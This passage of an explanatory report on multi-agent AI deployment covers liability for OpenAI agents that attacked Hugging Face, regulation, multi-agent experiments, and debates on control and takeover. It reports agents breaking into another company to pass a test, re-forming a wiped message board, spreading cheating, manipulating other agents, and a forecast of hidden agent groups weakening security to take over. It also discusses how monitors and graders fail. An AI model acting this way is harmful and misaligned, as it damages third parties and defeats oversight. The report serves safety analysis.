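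This approach avoids some of the difficulties of blaming someone for an agent's decision. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but California's case concerns the company's own safeguard choices and public statements. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". A summary in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) adds that he described it as one of "80 known incidents".

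OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. The first argument could help OpenAI if the question is whether it was more careless than its competitors. It helps less on foreseeability, because a risk that every major lab has identified is hard to call unforeseeable. The allegations have not been proved.

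The suit is also unusually easy to bring because OpenAI had publicly admitted that the agents were its own. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, list cases where nobody can identify a liable party as one of the failures of agent governance. A court can do little in such a case until someone has traced the agent.

### Three approaches to regulation

Otsuka and colleagues concluded in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents. The EU, Singapore and the United States have taken very different approaches to the subject:

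| | Legal status on 5 December 2026 | Responsibility for an agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding law, in force since August 2024, with duties that start in stages | Sets duties according to risk, but doesn't say who is responsible when an agent exceeds its authority |
| Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | Voluntary guidance, published in January 2026 | Asks organisations to keep people accountable, but creates no new liability |
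| US SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, with no legal force | Would make developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties |

The EU AI Act is the only one of the three that companies must obey, but its transparency rules would do little to help the supplier. From August 2026, Article 50 requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Chan and colleagues suggest that agent IDs could help companies meet such duties. But the supplier could know that the customer is an AI system and still not know who owns it or how much it may spend.

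Singapore's framework deals with agents more directly. It recommends that organisations limit risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls and help users act responsibly. A wholesaler could use it to decide who should approve large orders, but a supplier left with an unpaid bill would still have to rely on ordinary contract law.

The American draft goes furthest on liability. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that it would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The draft had one Republican backer in early December and wouldn't override stronger state laws. As described, its liability rule fits the Medicare breach well, because a model took an unintended action against an outside organisation. It fits the wholesaler's order less well, because the agent had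 permission to place orders and most of the loss may fall on the wholesaler, which isn't a third party.

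## The arguments for and against deploying many agents

People who have studied the same experiments and incidents disagree about whether companies should run so many agents. Liability rules determine who pays when an agent does harm, but they don't settle this question.

### What many agents get done

The main argument for large deployments is the amount of work they can do. Anthropic gave 45 agents a virtual machine each, a shared forum, and the same instruction to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent checked whether each reported flaw was real and new. Running on Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and used 27 million tokens. Agents that worked independently, each on an assigned section of code, found 21 flaws and used 6.5 million tokens.

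By those figures, the group used about 102,000 tokens per flaw and the independent agents about 310,000. But Anthropic had told the independent agents to search the core code of each project, and roughly half of the group's flaws lay outside it. Within the core code, the two methods seemed about equally efficient. The group's advantage therefore came mostly from its freedom to search wherever flaws looked easiest to find, and independent agents with the same freedom might have matched it.

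The two lists had only 12 flaws in common. The group missed nine flaws that the independent agents found with a quarter of the tokens, so a company that wanted secure software would benefit from using both methods. An attacker could also use both. Anderson thinks having many agents helps attackers more than these results suggest, because the agents can act at once, before the defenders respond.

Searching for flaws suits a group because one agent's miss doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic got much worse results when it had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. All the games were bad, whether the agents organised themselves, had fixed roles or took orders from an agent acting as chief executive. Groups of 80 agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the program respectively, but most were never added. Opus 4.8 and Mythos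 Preview agents got more changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still finished most of their changes.

#### What reaches the customer

Software companies have the best records of what AI adds to people's output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program. Developers who were active in a given month averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

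Some of that rise had other causes. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of co-workers in the same months, and they cautiously estimate that AI raised output by 46%, or roughly 14 of the 44 pull requests. By then the company was spending $856 a month per developer on its main AI tool, or about $60 for each extra pull request, which is cheap compared with an engineer's time.

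Human review did not keep pace with the number of pull requests, which roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. Each reviewer therefore had twice as many to handle. The share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so with the higher total, roughly nine times as many changes a month went without human review as before. AI reviewers covered 84% of all changes by the end, up from about 19%.

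The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, which is good evidence that quality did not obviously collapse. It is weaker evidence about security flaws, which can go unnoticed for years. The company was also an unusually favourable place to try AI, with no limit on what developers could spend.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that AI coding tools increased the amount of code written more than the amount of software released or used. Among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using every generation of tool up to autonomous agents raised the number of saved code changes by 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. Four large app stores gained new apps at varying rates, yet total use of newly launched apps didn't increase in any of them. The new apps may be poor, or customers may not have found them yet.

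Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by the human work that still has to happen between writing code and releasing it. They estimate that AI's contribution and people's are hard to substitute for each other, with an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 (at 0, neither could replace the other at all). For a single stage of production, with equal weight on each contribution for simplicity, that gives:

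output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is the amount of code that developers produce with AI, and H is the human work of turning it into a product. Both start at 1, so output is 1. If A rises by 180%, to 2.8, output rises by 24%. Even an infinite amount of code would raise output by only 26%. But if H doubles while A is 2.8, output is 127% higher than at the start.

In this model, a company that already has plenty of agents writing code gains almost nothing from adding more, but it gains a lot from speeding up the human stages, by hiring people or giving the work to AI. The company He and colleagues studied did some of both but relied mostly on AI. The economic case for agents is therefore in tension with the usual assurance that people will check their work, because the checking holds output back.

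Both studies measured programmers using AI tools, often with a person directing each session. A large fleet of independent agents could produce more, or waste more of its effort, as the game-building groups did.

### Many limited agents or one powerful system

Some researchers favour many agents because they think a single all-purpose agent would be more dangerous. In 2019 Eric Drexler argued that superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from many coordinated services with bounded tasks than from one such agent, a model he called "comprehensive AI services" (described in Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, *Distributional AGI Safety*, 2025). A service that translates a contract, for example, has no need to acquire money or computers for later, because its job ends when the translation is done.

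Drexler has since adapted the idea to language models in what he calls "role architectures". Separate models, or separate instances of one model, propose plans, criticise them and carry them out, while people choose between the plans. Suppose Martin, the wholesaler's purchasing manager, wants to cut delivery costs. One agent proposes four plans, a second estimates what each would cost, and a third looks for legal problems. Martin picks a plan, and a fourth agent tries it in one town for a month. Each agent stops after a single task and carries no memories into the next task. A bad plan would have to get past two critics and Martin, and would then affect only one town.

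Such an agent only has to behave acceptably in its own role, which is much easier to achieve and test than good behaviour in every situation. But few of the agents in this year's incidents worked like that. An OpenClaw agent keeps lasting memories, wakes itself on a timer and can rewrite its own instructions. The incidents are therefore weak evidence against Drexler's design, and his argument does little to justify the agents companies run.

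Small roles also create a danger, because each piece of a harmful project can look innocent. Anderson cites a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which hackers divided the work among Claude subagents. In Martin's case, the people who choose the plans and the critics who examine them are supposed to see the whole, and the design depends on their doing so.

#### General intelligence in pieces

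Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind start from a similar picture but find it less comforting. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do any task people routinely do. Their "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that a network of agents could reach that level before any single agent does. They give the example of a financial report that no single agent could produce alone. One agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends, and an orchestrator puts the report together.

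They expect such networks because the best general model is too expensive for most jobs, so companies buy cheaper specialised ones and connect them. The network will grow slowly if connecting agents stays difficult, but if common standards make it very easy, the network could grow faster than anyone builds safeguards for it.

This kind of AGI might have no clear date of arrival. Its abilities could build up slowly or jump when someone adds a better orchestrator to existing agents. Testing each agent separately would miss either change. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve tasks that none of their members can solve alone, and for clusters of agents that keep working together. They also propose four layers of protection: market rules, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. In the strictest version of the market, agents would trade in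 a closed environment, and a person would check their output before it affected anything outside.

Layers like these protect well only if they tend to fail at different times. They also cost money. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) objects that thorough safety certification could make an agent slower and more expensive to run, so uncertified competitors would win its customers. A market meant to reward safe agents could then drive them out unless customers or regulators insist on certificates.

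The largest unplanned group so far, OpenAI's in July, only partly fits the hypothesis. Nearly all its agents ran on one model, so they weren't a patchwork of specialists, but METR thought that together they did things one agent probably couldn't have done. In Anthropic's search for flaws, identical agents also came to specialise in different kinds of flaw. A group may therefore gain abilities even if its agents all run on the same model, which makes the warning more relevant to a company that runs a thousand copies of one.

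*Agentic Mess (A Failure Story)* (von Wendt, Bharadia and colleagues, 2023) imagined something like this early on. In the story, thousands of specialised open-source agents hire each other through online marketplaces. Someone connects a self-improving agent to the network, and its copies escape. In a comment on the story, Daniel Kokotajlo doubted that open-source models were good enough for this and expected the best systems to remain in the big laboratories. July's group did form inside a big laboratory, but researchers have since built worms with open-weight models, so his doubt about open-source models is less reassuring than it was.

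### Whether groups grow more ambitious

Anderson argues that groups of limited agents tend to take up larger goals, which, if true, would make the case for such agents much weaker. Anderson credits the core of the argument to a post by Hu and Mallen on the risk of agent swarms taking over.

Part of the argument is that agents with ambitious goals have more reason to recruit partners. They need more computing power, skills or access, while an agent with a modest goal can usually reach it alone. Suppose a company has 990 agents with modest goals that seek help 1% of the time, and ten with ambitious goals that seek help half the time. The ambitious agents are 1% of the total but about a third of those that seek help.

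In July, agents did mostly look for others after getting stuck. But they got stuck because many of their tasks were impossible, and passing a test isn't an ambitious goal. Anderson replies that more capable agents will get stuck less often on modest goals, so those that still need help will increasingly be the ones with large goals. That seems plausible only if companies stop giving agents impossible tasks, which they have no reliable way to do.

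Anderson also expects goals to drift within a group, because if agents occasionally pick up new goals, those with the most ambitious ones will try hardest to win others over. Anderson acknowledges that the July evidence goes against this, because the group kept to its narrow goal of passing the test. The experiments with mind viruses don't support a general tendency towards ambition either, since devotion to whales spread on more models than the idea that AI should dominate humans.

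Finally, Anderson argues that shutdowns favour the groups that are hardest to get rid of. The agents did start a new message board after OpenAI wiped the first, which shows persistence, but a group can be very persistent about something small. The second board could also have appeared because training had taught the model to collaborate, without any competition between groups. The effect might be real over many rounds of shutdowns, but a single restart isn't enough to show it.

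So the claim that groups become more ambitious is a reasonable prediction with little direct support. But the goal in July was narrow, and Hugging Face was still harmed. An agent whose only goal is to pass a test may still break into another company to look for the answers, so the danger also depends on what agents are willing and able to do for a small goal.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, suggests that agents can develop misaligned goals more easily when they create their own ways to communicate. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators in July, makes a more specific forecast, quoted on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money. Cotra thinks that within six months leading agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company. The group might then recruit newer and stronger models and weaken the company's security until it could take over. Nobody has seen agents do this,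 and the forecast depends on capabilities continuing to improve very fast.

### Agents that check other agents

Supporters of large deployments can answer that more agents also means more guards. Doug noticed that Natalie was manipulating Mira, agents with a one-paragraph warning stopped mind viruses, and the classifier in Claude Code blocked dangerous commands far more often than people did. The 45 agents that searched for flaws also reviewed each other's reports, which helped keep mistaken ones off the final list.

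In a Google DeepMind experiment, about 100 agents worked on maths problems. Some began to cheat, and the cheating spread. Clark reports that other agents noticed and tried to counter it but lacked the tools. In July, by contrast, agents had grounds to object, but almost none considered telling a person. An agent can be a useful guard only if it recognises the problem, is willing to act, and has either some power to stop it or someone to tell.

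It also has to make different mistakes from the agents it checks. If two reviewers each miss a share m of all faults, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is:

m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of faults get past both. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.39, the average Kohli found among nine models on a different kind of task, 4.5% get past both. The second reviewer still more than halves the number of missed faults, so it is worth having, but a company that assumed independence would expect less than a quarter of the faults that actually get through.

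Anderson warns that if a developer uses an AI grader to penalise bad behaviour during training, but the behaviour still earns high rewards when the grader misses it, models will learn to misbehave more subtly. A guard that works well on today's agents could therefore work less well on new agents trained against it. This is a reason to keep some checks out of training and use them only for measurement.

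### Learning while the stakes are low

Another argument for deploying agents now is that people learn from small failures. OpenAI and AISI both tightened their monitoring after the July incidents, and lawyers and regulators now have real cases to work with. If companies had waited until agents were far more capable, the first such incident might have been much worse.

This argument assumes that someone records the failures and passes them on. Chace (2026), in *We're flying blind on agents*, writes that nobody appears to be tracking how many agents are running or how often they fail. Research firms survey the buyers, AI laboratories see only the traffic to their own models, and cloud companies see only the agents that customers register with them. None of them can see an open-weight model running on a company's own machines. Much of what the public knows about July comes from OpenAI, which,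 as Platformer points out, didn't have to publish so much detail.

Companies can also fail to learn from their own warnings, as OpenAI did with the message board its staff saw in June.

The argument also assumes that the stakes rise slowly. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If each serious incident had a 5% chance of doing irreparable damage, the chance of getting through ten without such damage would be about 60%. Learning from ten incidents might be worth a risk of 1 in 10,000 each, but hardly 5%. Nobody knows the true risk or how fast it changes as agents improve.

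Some of these lessons can be learned without a public deployment. Anthropic ran its experiments on pricing, job queues and conflicting instructions in closed environments. It expects people to find out how to make groups of agents behave well either "deliberately and early" or by default in production, and prefers the first. Simulations miss things, as the makers of artificial office workflows know, so they can't entirely replace real use. But a company could experiment with a thousand agents before giving that many access to its customers.

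### The cases for restraint

Warnings about agents predate the current products. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), Alan Chan and colleagues identified four features that make a system more agentic: people give it a goal without specifying how to reach it, it affects the world directly, it acts as if pursuing an objective, and it plans over long periods. They warned of delayed harms across society and of people losing power collectively, and insisted that a system's agency doesn't relieve its makers of responsibility. Coding agents now have all four features. In later work on agent IDs and rollbacks, Chan accepts that agents are arriving and tries to make them manageable.

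#### Keeping a person in control

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then at Hugging Face, argued that the risks to people grow as they hand over more control to AI agents. At the top level of their scale of autonomy, a system can write and run new code without human constraints. They opposed developing systems at that level and wanted people to remain able to intervene, because mistakes at one step can carry over into the next and because people tend to trust fluent systems too much.

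People supervise routine work poorly, as Anthropic's testers showed, so a rule that a human must approve every action would technically satisfy the proposal but protect almost nobody. This is a stronger objection to approval buttons than to restraining agents in general. A spending limit or a narrow permission also keeps people in control, and it works when nobody is paying attention. It is harder to say how useful agents would remain under such limits, since companies pay for agents largely to avoid supervising them.

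#### AI that doesn't act

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more radical alternative, a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own and take no actions. It would build theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with an honest estimate of its uncertainty. They hoped it could speed up research, including safety research, without the dangers of an agent that pursues an aim. It could also guard against harmful actions by other systems, by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking it if the chance was too high.

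A guard of this kind would have less reason than another agent to join in the misconduct it was watching. But a system that gives excellent answers is easy to turn into an agent, because ordinary software can query it for the next step and carry out the answer. The company that built it could refuse to do this, but a competitor or someone with a stolen copy might not. A system that only answers questions is also of limited use to customers who want tasks done, such as paying invoices. The proposal is therefore strongest for research and for checking on agents, where good answers are most of what people need.

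#### Losing influence without a disaster

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control even if no agent rebels or breaks into anything. On this argument, economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI takes over those roles one by one, people will have less to bargain with, and institutions can drift away from what people want even if everyone involved makes sensible decisions. Losing influence in one area can then speed up losses in another, for example if wealthy companies with few employees use their money to shape the law.

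Demirer and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring. If releases still depend on human work, the people who do that work keep some leverage. But this could change quickly. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI reviewers covered more changes than human reviewers within months of the new target. People still approved about half of all changes without writing a comment, while the share they commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. In theory, developers could remain responsible for every change while having less and less influence over them.

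What happened at one software company falls far short of people losing their influence across society, and those developers may have been glad to hand over dull work. Still, this way of losing influence is easier to observe than a takeover by agents, because companies already record who reviews what and whose objections change the outcome. Slowing deployment would also do more to prevent it than better monitoring of individual agents, since each agent may be doing exactly what its owner wants.

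### The view that it is an ordinary management problem

Many people in business think that talk of catastrophe distracts from familiar failings. *Forget the AI apocalypse, businesses face a real risk in agent sprawl* (Edwards, 2026) urges companies to govern their agents to prevent security problems and runaway costs. Chace, who takes the dangers more seriously, cites an analysis in which the research firm Forrester seldom attributed agents' failures to the model. More often the customer hadn't defined success, the agent lacked the necessary tools or data, or testing hadn't kept up with changing conditions.

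Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, takes a similar view of this summer's incidents. Machine-learning systems have long found shortcuts that meet a stated goal in ways their designers didn't intend. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Mitchell told Scientific American. She objects to calling that an AI "going rogue". Newport likewise called the explanation for swarms "relatively mundane", but later had to correct it.

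This view has a lot of merit. Ines's forgotten agent needed a sponsor, and in *EAIR*'s simulated offices, attaching the right permissions to each request stopped the leaks. A company that can't list its agents should probably make that list before it addresses the risks of superintelligence.

It explains the events of July less well. Many of OpenAI's agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. They were careless with other people's property in pursuit of a goal, a familiar kind of failure, but the scale and speed were new. Scientific American makes the related point that agents with a broad goal and access to the real world can do damage without an agenda of their own. Someone can therefore call the problem ordinary and still think it severe. Managers also treat fraud and industrial accidents as ordinary problems, and they use inspectors, mandatory reports and the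 power to close a plant to deal with them.

### The facts in dispute

Several of these disagreements turn on facts that researchers could investigate:

| Question | What depends on the answer | A study that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI review catch the faults that human review used to catch? | Whether companies can remove the human bottleneck safely | Plant the same faults in work for human and AI reviewers, and track real faults for years |
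| Do groups of agents take up larger goals over time? | Whether many limited agents are safer than one powerful one | Run closed groups for months, shut some down at random, and compare the goals of those that re-form |
| Do guards fail on the same cases as the agents they check? | How much safety extra agents add | Test pairs of models on the same planted misconduct |
| Do small incidents usually come before large ones? | Whether gradual deployment teaches enough in time | Require companies to report incidents and near misses, with their severity |
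| How much useful work can narrow or non-acting systems do? | What restraint would cost | Give the same jobs to open-ended agents and to fixed roles, and compare cost and harm |

Better data on the fourth question may come too late, because past incidents are weak evidence about agents much more capable than those involved. People will have to decide how many agents to run while the answer is still uncertain, and they differ in how much risk they will accept for a given benefit.

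They also differ on who should make that choice. A company that deploys agents gets most of the profit, but some of the risk falls on people who never agreed to it. Hugging Face had no part in designing OpenAI's test, and Australians who used Medicare had no say in how OpenAI researched medical spending. Someone who thinks a deployment is worth its total risk can still argue that the company should have to ask, insure or compensate the people who bear it.
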